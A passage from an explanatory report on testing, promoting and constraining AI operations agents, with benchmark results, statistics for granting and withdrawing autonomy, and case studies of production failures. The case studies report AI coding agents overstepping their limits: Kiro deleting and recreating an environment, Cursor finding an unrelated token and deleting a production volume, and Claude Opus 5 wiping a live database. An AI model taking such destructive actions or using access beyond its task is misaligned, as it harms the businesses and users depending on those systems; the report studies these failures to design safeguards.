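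Rushed changes can also cause outages. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the US director of national intelligence had attributed an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA) to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

An operator can compare the risk of applying an untested patch with the risk of waiting. Suppose the patch has a 2% chance of stopping payments for two hours. If an outage costs $1,000 a minute, the average loss from patching is 0.02 × $120,000 = $2,400. Suppose also that the flaw is exposed to the internet, with a 1% chance each day of a break-in that would cost $1 million. Each day of delay then costs $10,000 on average, or about $7 a minute.

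A 14-minute canary release costs about $100 in added risk and saves $1,200 if it catches half of all bad patches. Another day of tests would cost $10,000 and save at most the remaining $1,200. If only employees can reach the flaw and the chance of a break-in is 0.01% a day, the extra day costs $100 and is probably worth it. In an emergency, the company should shorten its tests but not skip them, because most of the benefit comes in the first few minutes.

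### Switching to post-quantum cryptography

On 2 December 2026, the NSA (2026) urged the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. It cited recent discoveries by leading AI companies that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials see no immediate threat, but the call came a month before a 1 January deadline in the NSA's existing plan for the switch.

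The payment company doesn't run national security systems, so the call doesn't bind it. It has good reason to start anyway, because the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows how urgent the work is. A company is too late if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how many years the data must stay secret, *y* how many years the switch will take, and *z* how many years remain before somebody can break the current encryption. If payment records must stay secret for seven years and the switch takes two, today's encryption has to hold for nine.

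The NSA's sequence starts with an inventory, then a risk assessment, then the changes. Operations agents are well suited to the inventory because cryptography is scattered across source code, server settings, certificates, suppliers' manuals and old scripts, and an agent can read all of them without permission to change anything. The agent should also compare its list with the algorithms that real connections use, since documents go out of date. For each entry, the company needs to know what data the cryptography protects, who owns the system, and whether anyone can update it.

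Compatibility tests come next, because the new methods use larger keys. In a common version of ML-KEM, the US standard for agreeing on a secret key, the public key is 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for a widely used older method. The opening message of a connection may therefore not fit in one network packet, and some old equipment mishandles messages split across packets. The company should test every kind of device that connects to it, including old browsers and the card terminals in its customers' shops. Small devices may also lack the memory or processing power for the new methods.

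During the switch, the servers can offer both methods and prefer the new one. The company turns this on in stages, starting with a canary, and counts failures separately for each type of device. Because the old method is still available, the company can switch back within minutes, although any traffic it then sends could again be decrypted later. It removes the old method only when almost no devices still need it.

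A check that every server supports ML-KEM can pass while every connection still uses the old method, perhaps because a load balancer in front of the servers doesn't support ML-KEM. The company should measure the share of real connections that use ML-KEM.

Some equipment will never meet the new standard. Many devices accept an update only if it carries a valid signature, and the method for checking that signature may be fixed in the hardware. The NSA warns that such devices may need replacing, and *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that they include some equipment on sale today. An agent can't repair such a device, but it can read purchase orders and flag the device before the company buys it.

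## Testing an agent and widening its authority

Even with every safeguard described so far, a company may not know how often its operations agent picks the wrong action. It has to find out before the agent acts on customers' payments without approval, so it tests the agent in stages, starting where mistakes do no harm. The agent first investigates past incidents from saved records, then works on a copy of the system in which engineers have deliberately caused faults. Next, in shadow mode, it decides what it would do about live incidents, but no software carries out its decisions. It then moves to approval mode, and finally to bounded autonomy for one kind of action.

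Zhao and colleagues grade evidence from E0, for an untested design, to E4, for a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harm. The five stages fit their scale roughly as follows.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | Whether the agent finds the cause that engineers confirmed | Whether its fix would have worked | E2 |
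| Injected faults in a copy | Whether its actions restore service, and what else they break | How it handles faults that nobody thought to inject | E1 |
| Shadow mode | Whether it decides sensibly, and in time, on current incidents | What its actions would have done | E3 |
| Approval mode | Whether the actions that people approve work | What happens when nobody filters its proposals | E3 |
| Bounded autonomy for one action | Whether customers are better off, if there is a comparison group | Whether it can handle any other action | E4 with a comparison group, otherwise E3 |

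Replaying past incidents gets a higher grade than injecting faults into a copy of the system because the incidents really happened. But the agent can change things only in the copy, so a company needs both tests. Zhao and colleagues require that a claim never go beyond the most realistic setting in which someone tested it. An agent tested only on replayed incidents may be good at diagnosis, but there is no evidence that it can repair anything.

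### Replaying past incidents

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built a replay system for its investigation agent. In *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, Barton writes that each test case pairs the true cause, which the agent never sees, with a snapshot of the signals available when the problem occurred. The company has to save the snapshot early because monitoring data expires.

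Datadog's first snapshots made the test too easy because they held only the signals connected with the fault. When Datadog added data from neighbouring and similarly named components, the agent's pass rate fell by about 11%. For the payment incident, a replay with only the memory graph and one release from that evening would almost reveal the cause. A realistic replay would also include the evening's three other releases and a search service with errors of its own.

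Replays also catch changes that help the agent in some cases but make it worse in others. Datadog once added the name of the affected service to the information its agent starts with. This helped in a handful of tests, but it brought in irrelevant data that confused other investigations, and nobody noticed until the agent was missing causes across many of them. Datadog now runs the whole set of replays every week, and it tested a new model on the set within days of the model's release.

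The answers need checking too. Datadog's agent helps write them from customers' feedback, and people review the ones with low confidence scores. This cut the time to validate a case by more than 95%. The agent can introduce its own misunderstandings into the answers, so Barton reports that Datadog compared the results with human judgements.

Google sorts its reference answers by quality, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain. Simple automatic rules produce "bronze" answers, and human experts verify "gold" ones. Software also produces "silver" answers, and Google uses the gold set to calibrate how far to trust them. Suppose 10% of the bronze answers are wrong and an agent is right 95% of the time. Scored against bronze, the agent would seem to be right only about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.90), provided its mistakes don't coincide with the errors in the answers. If the agent and the automatic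 rules both tend to blame the latest release, the score will be too high.

Google collects gold answers with little effort. When an on-call engineer declares an incident mitigated, Google's software suggests the exact mitigation, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects it. But a tired engineer could accept a wrong suggestion as easily as a wrong approval request.

Google tests its agents every night on a changing set of recent incidents. Ordinary code scores the final mitigation, which must exactly match the gold answer, including the program and version. A vague suggestion to "roll back" therefore counts as wrong. A language model grades the investigation that led to the mitigation. When AI Operator fails a case, the grading model can file a bug with a plan for improving the agent.

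Datadog tracks, among other measures, whether its agent succeeds at least once in several attempts at the same case. This common measure is misleading for an agent that will act alone. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 51% chance of succeeding all three times. In production, a wrong first action affects customers even if the third would have been right.

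### Breaking a copy of the system

Public benchmarks inject faults into small applications running under simulated customer traffic. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 problems, one at a time. The agent first submitted a diagnosis, which a language model graded against a checklist of nine questions. The agent then tried to fix the system, and software checked whether it had recovered.

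Claude Code, a coding agent, diagnosed the most problems (72.6%). STRATUS, the system that undoes each failed fix before trying another, mitigated the most (78.5%). Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The highest share of problems that any agent both diagnosed and mitigated in the same run was 60.7%.

Depending on the agent, a wrong diagnosis still led to a successful fix 22% to 62% of the time. Some agents matched a familiar symptom to a standard remedy, and some revised their diagnosis after noticing that the fault persisted. When Clark and colleagues added brief, harmless disturbances, every agent's diagnoses got worse, because the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly. The agents also did much worse on 13 problems of types missing from earlier benchmarks. In one, a disk returned occasional read errors. STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application every time and never proposed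 checking the disk.

Newer models score much higher. In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that an agent from their company, Cognition, diagnosed and fixed all 17 faults in SREGym-Lite, a smaller test set, when running on either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. A rival agent, CloudThinker, also reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra. Claude Sonnet 5, released a few months earlier, had a best published score of 45.1%, but it ran in a different agent.

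An agent with a perfect score on 17 faults could still fail on up to 16% of similar ones. Rachleff and colleagues acknowledge that production is harder, with old systems and huge amounts of data, and that agents there still stop at the first plausible cause. Their remedy is a second agent that looks for mistakes such as treating correlation as causation.

Results also depend heavily on the test. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as Cognition's announcement, contains 20 tasks built by hand on real open-source applications. The best model configuration passed 64.3%. Some failures were incomplete repairs, and others were fixes that broke something else.

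### Sixty faults in ninety minutes

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) tests agents on a continuous stream of faults. Each run injects about 60 faults at an increasing rate over an hour, then continues for half an hour with no new ones. The agent must work out from a list of alerts how many problems there are and which alerts belong together. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and none repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

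Those two numbers are compatible because the score gives credit for partial progress:

score = 100 × (1 − *d* ÷ 2) × average over all faults of (*a* + *ab* + *abc*) ÷ 3

For each fault, *a* is 1 if the agent correctly links the fault's alerts to an incident, *b* is 1 if it names the right service and the faulty part, and *c* is 1 if it repairs the fault in time. Each is otherwise 0. If the agent attempts a forbidden action at any point in the run, *d* is 1 and the score halves.

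Suppose an agent faces four faults. It handles one completely, links another to an incident but blames the wrong part, and misses the other two. Its score is 100 × (1 + ⅓ + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 33.3. An agent that linked every fault to an incident but never found a cause or repaired anything would get the same score.

The conditions were much harsher than in SREGym:

| | SREGym | SRE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|
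| Work at one time | One problem | About six active faults on average, 11 at most |
| Time available | Up to 30 minutes a problem | 4 to 12 minutes a fault |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Best repair result | 78.5% mitigated | 2.4% repaired while active |

The time limits alone rule out many repairs. The software starts the agent every two minutes and stops it after 110 seconds, so the agent gets about two turns during a four-minute fault. In one of the rare successes, an agent rolled back a faulty release three minutes after it appeared. The service took up to another five minutes to recover, and the benchmark would have removed the fault two minutes later anyway. In another run, Claude Code found the correct rollback after several failed attempts, but only two minutes before the fault ended, which was too late to count.

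A fixed script with no language model had the second-highest score, 33.5, and the highest repair rate, 2.4%. This suggests that the schedule is difficult for any method, though agents also chose poor remedies. One simple agent aimed 44 of its 46 actions at faults that were never repaired. With Kimi K2.5, one method left about 50% more customer requests slow or failing than a run with no agent. Companies should include a run with no agent in their tests, because some faults clear up without help and an agent can make them worse.

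The same simple agent repaired 50% of faults when there were five in a run, 18% when there were ten, and 0.6% when there were about sixty. The faults in the shorter runs also stayed active until the end, so the agent had more time to repair them.

Tian and colleagues chose cheaper models, with a budget of less than $8 a run, because on-call teams process many alerts a day. They published no runs with stronger models. Given the jump in SREGym-Lite scores, a model such as GPT-6 Astra would probably do much better, unless its thinking took too long for a two-minute turn. The schedule is also a stress test that they did not design to resemble a typical hour, so it is most relevant to a large outage, when many things fail together. A company can make a fairer test by injecting faults at the rate of its own worst hour.

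ORCA-bench, another demanding test, has 1,079 on-call diagnosis tasks on a live system. Zhao and colleagues report that in up to 40% of its cases, agents named causes that did not exist, and that access to the source code changed the results on every measure. An operator should therefore test an agent with the same access it will have in production.

### Shadow mode and approval mode

Shadow mode tests an agent on incidents whose cause nobody knows yet, so the software has to record each decision before the agent can learn the answer from people. In the payment incident, the on-call engineer might write in the team's chat that the evening's release looks suspicious. An agent that reads the chat and proposes a rollback a minute later would seem to have found the cause itself. The company can hide the chat from the agent or count only the decisions the agent made before the message.

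The company can also send the agent's decisions to the action gateway as dry runs. This shows how many the gateway would reject, and whether the agent requests actions it should never take.

Disagreements between the agent and the engineer are hard to score. If the agent would have drained the site and the engineer's rollback worked, the drain might have worked too. A colleague can judge both choices the next day, preferably without knowing which one came from the agent. Shadow mode also tests little beyond the agent's first decision, because the engineer's actions then change the course of the incident.

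The record must include the incidents that the agent declined to handle. If it attempts 40 of 100 eligible incidents and gets 38 right, its success rate is 95% of the incidents it attempted but only 38% of those eligible. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting both the attempted and the eligible incidents. They also want tests to count a well-judged escalation as a correct result, since an agent that always guesses is more dangerous than one that asks for help.

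In approval mode, the agent's actions begin to have real effects, but the approver blocks some of its mistakes, so the error rate in production understates the agent's own. Suppose the agent proposes 100 actions, the approver rejects eight bad ones, and two of the remaining 92 are wrong. The error rate in production is about 2%, but the agent's own rate is 10%, and the decision to remove the approver should be based on the agent's own rate.

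Malik describes promotion rules at Microsoft that count these rejections. An agent on the company's cloud network gains authority only if it stays within set limits for a minimum period on five measures: correct resolutions, time to resolve, unnecessary or incorrect actions, automatic rollbacks, and how often people overrule it. He doesn't publish the limits. At Google, agents need human approval at first and may act alone in specific, well-bounded situations after sustained, statistically significant success against the gold answers. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give figures for that threshold either.

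### Evidence from real deployments

Zhao and colleagues found that only two of 22 systems can change anything. This seems to conflict with what Google and Microsoft report, mainly because the audit covers different systems. It includes several research systems from Microsoft, but neither Malik's network agents nor Google's AI Operator. Zhao and colleagues searched for research papers and technical preprints until August 2026 and excluded claims that appeared only in marketing. Their count therefore covers only the published research they selected, and companies could be using many more agents.

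The audit's conclusion about evidence still applies to the deployments it left out. Of the two systems in the audit that can make changes, Nissist was tested in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, and STRATUS was tested only on simulated faults. Neither has a controlled comparison of outcomes in production. The accounts from Google and Microsoft would be rated E3 by the same standard, because they describe systems in use without such a comparison.

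Malik's reported drop from hours to minutes covers only the incidents that agents handle alone, and most of those are well understood. If the human average includes harder incidents, part of the drop comes from the difference in difficulty.

Google's one controlled result, the 10% cut in average time to mitigate, comes from the tool that only suggests a probable cause to an engineer. Google also reports a cut of roughly 44% from its Investigation Dashboards, which gather the relevant graphs, past incidents and instructions for the engineer. That figure covers only "supported incidents", and Google doesn't explain how it made the comparison. The dashboards draw on more than a hundred diagnostic tools that product teams wrote, so they may work best on problems those teams already understood.

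Both savings come from helping a person work faster, so they don't show how an agent would perform alone. It could save more time because nobody has to wake up, or lose time if a wrong action prolongs the outage.

Comparing the months before and after a company introduces an agent can give a misleading picture of the agent's effect. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a study of this kind, with two eight-week phases and a team of eight engineers who rotated weekly. Each engineer would have been on call for about one week in each phase, so a single bad week could change the result. The system and the team's experience also change over four months.

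Random assignment avoids most of these problems. For each memory alert on the payment service, software could choose at random whether the agent restarts the program alone or waits for approval. After a few months, the company could compare the two groups by how long customers were affected and how many restarts did harm. Zhao and colleagues found only one E4 result in the wider literature, from a fifteen-month comparison of Narya, an older system without a language model. Narya predicts failures of virtual machines and chooses among a few preventive actions. Its outcomes could be measured largely because it had so few actions to choose from.

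### How many successes justify promotion

An agent that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 300 independent decisions in a row right, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A perfect record over 300 such trials therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 1%.

In general, the number of trials without a mistake needed to rule out an error rate *p* is

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

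A single mistake raises the requirement by more than half.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no mistakes | Trials needed with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 3.75% | 79 | 125 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |

Which row matters depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the earlier database failover example, acting alone is worthwhile only if the agent is wrong less than 3.75% of the time. Showing that takes 79 correct failovers in a row, or about eight years for a company that has ten a year. The company can rehearse failovers in a copy of the system, but the results apply only to the faults it injects, so it should probably keep requiring approval for real failovers. For a restart, asking for approval does more harm than a mistake would, and a few dozen successful trials are enough to rule out an agent that is often wrong.

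Testing can't rule out a rare disaster. To show that no more than one restart in 20,000 would corrupt the stored payments, the company would need about 60,000 trials without any corruption, so it still has to keep the agent from restarting machines where this could happen.

The company should set the number of trials in advance and count every mistake. If it restarts the count after each mistake, even an agent that is wrong 1% of the time will eventually get 300 decisions right in a row, after about 1,900 decisions on average. The company would then promote the agent based on its last 300 decisions and ignore the earlier mistakes.

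### Why incidents are rarely independent

The calculation assumes that each trial is a separate test of the agent, but incidents tend to come in groups. One faulty release can cause memory alerts on 40 servers. If the agent handles the first correctly, it will probably handle the other 39 correctly too, so the company learns little more from all 40 alerts than from the first.

Statisticians adjust for this by estimating how many independent trials a set of related ones is worth:

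effective trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of incidents in each group and *r* is how similar the agent's results are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose 300 restarts came from 30 faults, with ten restarts each. If *r* is 0.5, they are worth 300 ÷ 5.5, or about 55 independent trials, and a perfect record is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.3%. If *r* is 1, they are worth only 30 trials, and the limit rises to 9.5%. A cautious company would simply count distinct causes.

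In Tian and colleagues' tests, an agent's performance varied widely with the mix of faults. They ran the same agent on the same application with different random schedules of about sixty faults each. The agent correctly linked 52% of the faults to incidents in one run and 20% in another, and its overall score ranged from 7.3 to 20.1, so a company that had seen only the best run would have badly overestimated the agent.

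Incidents can also be related because they occur in the same period. If all 300 trials happened in a quiet summer, they provide little evidence of how the agent will perform in the peak shopping season. It helps to require a minimum duration as well as a minimum number of trials, and to include at least one busy period.

Changing the agent also weakens the evidence gathered before the change. A new model may be better on average but worse at one kind of incident, as Datadog found when it tested Claude Opus 4.5. Cognition says its agent can use different models for different tasks and adopt stronger ones as they arrive. A customer buying such a product should ask for notice of model changes and repeat the replays before the new version acts alone. Zhao and colleagues recommend withdrawing a promotion when the evidence, the agent's tools or its permitted range of work changes substantially.

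### When to take authority away

Authority should be easier to lose than to gain. An unnecessary demotion costs some extra approvals, while a late one lets a faulty agent keep changing production. Software can therefore demote an agent immediately, but a person should approve each promotion. Rules for the payment service might look like this:

| Incident type | What the agent may do alone | What ends that authority | New mode |
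|---|---|---|---|
| High memory | Restart one copy of the program | Four harmful or ineffective restarts in the last 20 | Approval |
| Faulty canary release | Roll back the canary | Three unnecessary rollbacks in a month | Approval |
| Failure at one site | Drain the site | One drain that overloads another site | Approval |
| Any type | Any of these | A new model, changed tools or missing measurements | Shadow |

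The restart rule allows for ordinary bad luck. If the agent's normal error rate is 5%, the chance of four or more mistakes in a given set of 20 is only 1.6%. If the rate rises to 30%, the chance is 89%. Checking after every restart makes false demotions somewhat more common, but they do little harm. The drain rule demotes the agent after one mistake because a bad drain can stop payments for everyone, and drains are too rare to give a reliable error rate.

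Counting failures only by incident type can miss a pattern. If restarts fail once each under alerts for memory, slow responses and crashes, each type shows one failure, although restarts have failed three times. The company should also count failures by action. A person or fixed software should assign the incident type so that the agent can't move its own failures into another category.

At Microsoft, repeated human overrides trigger a review even when no action has failed, and the review can reveal that engineers are preventing the agent's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues would also watch for changes in how often the agent declines to act, how much its investigations cost, and how many incidents fall outside its approved range. After such a demotion, they would return the agent to shadow mode until it passes its replays and limited production trials again. If the demotion simply expired after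 a day, the agent would regain its authority with the same fault.

Demotion also returns work to people, often at a bad moment. If agents normally handle twenty incidents a night and a general failure reduces them all to giving advice, one on-call engineer with time for about two can't take over. The company needs to have more engineers it can call and to decide in advance which incidents can wait until morning.

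## Failures in production and the safeguards that were missing

Tests cover only the mistakes that somebody has thought of, so failures in live systems are worth studying too. Between December 2025 and July 2026, coding agents wiped two live databases and, according to AWS employees, deleted part of a service at AWS. An AWS outage in October 2025 did far more damage than these three incidents, and it involved no language model.

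### Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to see their cloud spending, failed for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported on the cause in February 2026 in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

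Employees told the newspaper that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. Changes normally need a second person's approval, but the engineers had not required it. One senior employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It added that the failure affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon didn't deny in the rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment or that the interruption lasted 13 hours, although an AWS spokesperson called the event "brief" in a statement to Reuters that The Standard published.

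The two accounts are mostly compatible, since the role made the deletion possible and the agent chose to do it. An engineer with the same role could have done the same, but Amazon doesn't say whether one would have. It also hasn't explained what the engineers asked Kiro to do or why recovery took so long. AWS wrote an internal report that, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, it never released.

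Amazon's statements about the earlier outage are harder to reconcile. It told the Financial Times that user error caused both incidents and that the earlier one did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". In its rebuttal, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the earlier incident affected only an internal system.

After the December incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and gave staff more training. In March 2026, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note from Amazon's retail business, which runs separately from AWS. According to the note, senior engineers had to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, but Amazon denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. It says only one of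 the recent retail outages involved such a tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki.

There is better evidence that Amazon tightened its controls on changes in general. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes three months of extra approvals and documentation for changes to about 335 critical retail systems, apparently whether or not AI helped write the changes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report that an early version of the meeting document named AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that this reference was removed before the meeting began.

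### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that some car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment when it found a login that didn't match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It looked for a credential, found an access token in an unrelated file, and sent a single command. Within nine seconds, the production database and its backups were gone. PocketOS's founder described the incident in a post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

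Crane writes that he created the token to add and remove web domains. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes a "long-lived account-scoped token" from a developer's machine, which means it gave access to everything in the account. These are probably the same token, with Crane describing its intended use and Railway the access it gave.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have used a safer token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane was therefore wrong about environments but seems to have been right about operations, because none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited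 to managing domains. A token for managing the live site's domains would have needed access to production, so even the narrowest one could presumably have deleted the production volume.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When he published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

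Railway later recovered all of the data, according to Abdelwahab. It keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) also reports that the data came back after two days. The harm was therefore a weekend of disruption for small businesses rather than the permanent loss Crane had feared.

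Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model's explanation can be plausible but false. One rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code, so the rule didn't clearly cover deleting a volume. A better-worded rule might have helped, but only if the model followed it.

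### A personal website, July 2026

In late July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's live database and let it work unsupervised to fix problems with the database's structure. The fullest account is Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, in Russian. The agent ran "migrate diff", a command in the database management tool Prisma that compares one database structure with another.

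For this comparison, Prisma uses a shadow database, a scratch copy on which it replays the project's saved changes. According to Prisma, the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The agent entered the live database's address in the shadow database setting, so Prisma erased the live data.

All 22 tables lost their contents, including user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma then began rebuilding the tables from an outdated set of changes, so two newer tables disappeared altogether. The agent stopped and reported that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources and rebuilt the rest.

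Nobody disputes this account, but it comes from one person's Reddit post. The three reports listed in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) are that post and two write-ups of it. One write-up dates the incident to early August, although Antipov had described it on 30 July. Prisma's explanation supports the technical part. Madden (2026) announced in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that version 8 of the tool would have no shadow database or reset command.

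### The AWS outage of October 2025

Many AWS services depend on DynamoDB, an AWS database service. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS uses software to keep them up to date. According to AWS, a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists which load balancers should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that one can continue if another fails.

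On the night of 19 October, two Enactors, here called A and B, got in each other's way:

1. A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and started applying it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and B quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. B started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
4. A reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check from step 1 was out of date by then.
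5. The clean-up deleted A's old plan, which was now in use, and this removed every address from the record.

From 11:48 p.m., programs that looked up DynamoDB in that region got no address. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and had restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m.

Recovery then caused a second failure. The software that manages AWS's physical servers depends on DynamoDB and had lost track of many servers during the outage. It tried to register them all again at once, but this took so long that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no written procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines. Later that morning, delays in applying network settings set off the false health-check failures that took working load balancers out of service.

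AWS says the whole event lasted about 14.5 hours. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), which relies on measurements from outside AWS, puts it at more than 15 hours and lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault.

### Which safeguards would have helped

The table gives judgements about what each safeguard would have done in each case. Those about Cost Explorer are the least certain because so little about it is public.

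| Safeguard | Cost Explorer | PocketOS | Personal website | AWS, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permission | Very likely prevents it | Almost certainly prevents it, if the token covers only domains | Almost certainly prevents it, if the agent can only read live data | No effect, since the software needed its access |
| Separate environments | Unknown | Prevents it only if no production token is within reach | Almost certainly prevents it | No effect |
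| Second approval | Probably prevents it | Very likely prevents it, if the hosting company enforces it | Doubtful, since the command looks harmless | Impractical, since updates are constant |
| Deletion delay | Unknown | Almost certainly cuts the outage to minutes or hours | No effect, since Prisma emptied the tables directly | Probably prevents it |
| Independent backup | Unknown | Limits the loss of data, not the outage | Limits the loss of data | No effect |
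| Shared locks | No effect | No effect | No effect | Very likely prevents it, if the lock covers both check and change |

In the Cost Explorer failure, the most likely missing safeguard was a role with narrower permissions, because Amazon blames the role. A second approval would probably also have prevented the failure, if the reviewer had seen that the plan included a deletion.

Kiro's permission prompts go to the person who gave it the task, so they don't provide a second person's approval. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that during one week, users of the command-line version approved 97.1% of requests and started 13.4% of sessions with approvals switched off. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but Giri and Raina agree that a prompt is useful only when the user has a real decision to make.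 Since November 2026, users have been able to let a language model review actions that their own rules don't cover. It approves routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user when unsure. This should reduce fatigue from repeated prompts, but a company still needs a fixed rule against deleting production systems.

At PocketOS, the deletion command would have failed if the token had been limited to managing domains. But an agent that searches files for one credential may search for another. A delay before deletion is safer because it works whichever token the agent finds, provided the agent can't cancel the delay. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. If the API had also waited, the application would still have gone down, but Crane could have undone the deletion as soon as he noticed it. Railway has since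 added the delay to the API and also delays deleting backups.

A separate environment would almost certainly have saved the personal website, because an agent working on a copy, with no address or password for the live database, would have erased only the copy. A rule that blocks commands containing "delete" or "drop" would have let "migrate diff" through. A human reviewer could easily have missed the problem too, unless the approval request had shown that the shadow and live addresses were the same.

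At the time of the October outage, AWS already updated each DNS record in a single transaction, so two Enactors couldn't write to it at the same moment. But Enactor A had compared the plans' ages before it began, outside that transaction. Judging by AWS's explanation, repeating the comparison as part of each write would almost certainly have stopped step 4. Locking the whole set of records would also have worked, but one slow Enactor would then have held up the others. A delay before deleting old plans would probably have helped too, because a newer plan would have replaced Enactor A's before the clean-up removed it.

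Independent backups limit the loss from failures like these, though they would have prevented none of them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes a case without AI in which Google deleted a $124 billion fund's systems. Google's copies in other regions didn't prevent the loss, and the fund recovered because it also had a backup with another company.

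### Why the record cannot give a failure rate

In all three agent cases, a coding assistant had inherited a person's access or found a credential. None involved a dedicated operations agent working through an action gateway. The Cost Explorer case comes closest, since engineers had apparently asked the agent to resolve a problem in production. The cases are strong evidence against giving a coding assistant an administrator's login, but they are little evidence about the more restricted agents at Google and Microsoft. Those agents could still fail in ways that never become public.

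There is also no count of the actions that went well. If 100 actions on live systems did serious harm in a year, the rate would be one in 100,000 if agents took 10 million actions, but one in 1,000 if they took only 100,000. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures that would let anyone check.

Companies also choose what to publish. AWS promises a public report when an incident has "broad and significant customer impact", and the Cost Explorer failure was presumably too small to qualify. The October outage is therefore the best documented of the four, but it provides no evidence about language models. The evidence about Kiro consists of a leak and a denial. The PocketOS failure became known because the company's founder was angry enough to write about it. Accounts of success are just as selective,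 since they mostly come from companies that built or sell the agents.

Deciding what counts as an AI failure can be hard. In the PocketOS case, an agent ran the harmful command. In Amazon's retail business, a person acted on an AI tool's bad advice, and Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI". The NSA outage of November 2026, which officials linked to rushed patching, involved AI only in finding the flaws. A database that counts all three kinds of incident will have a very different total from one that counts only those in which an agent ran the harmful command.

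Incident databases can also repeat mistakes in news reports. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes outages in both the online store and AWS to poor review of AI-generated code. Amazon denies that AI wrote any of the code involved in the retail outages, or that those outages affected AWS. The OECD summary is labelled as AI-generated, and the entry does not mention that the story is disputed.

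### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

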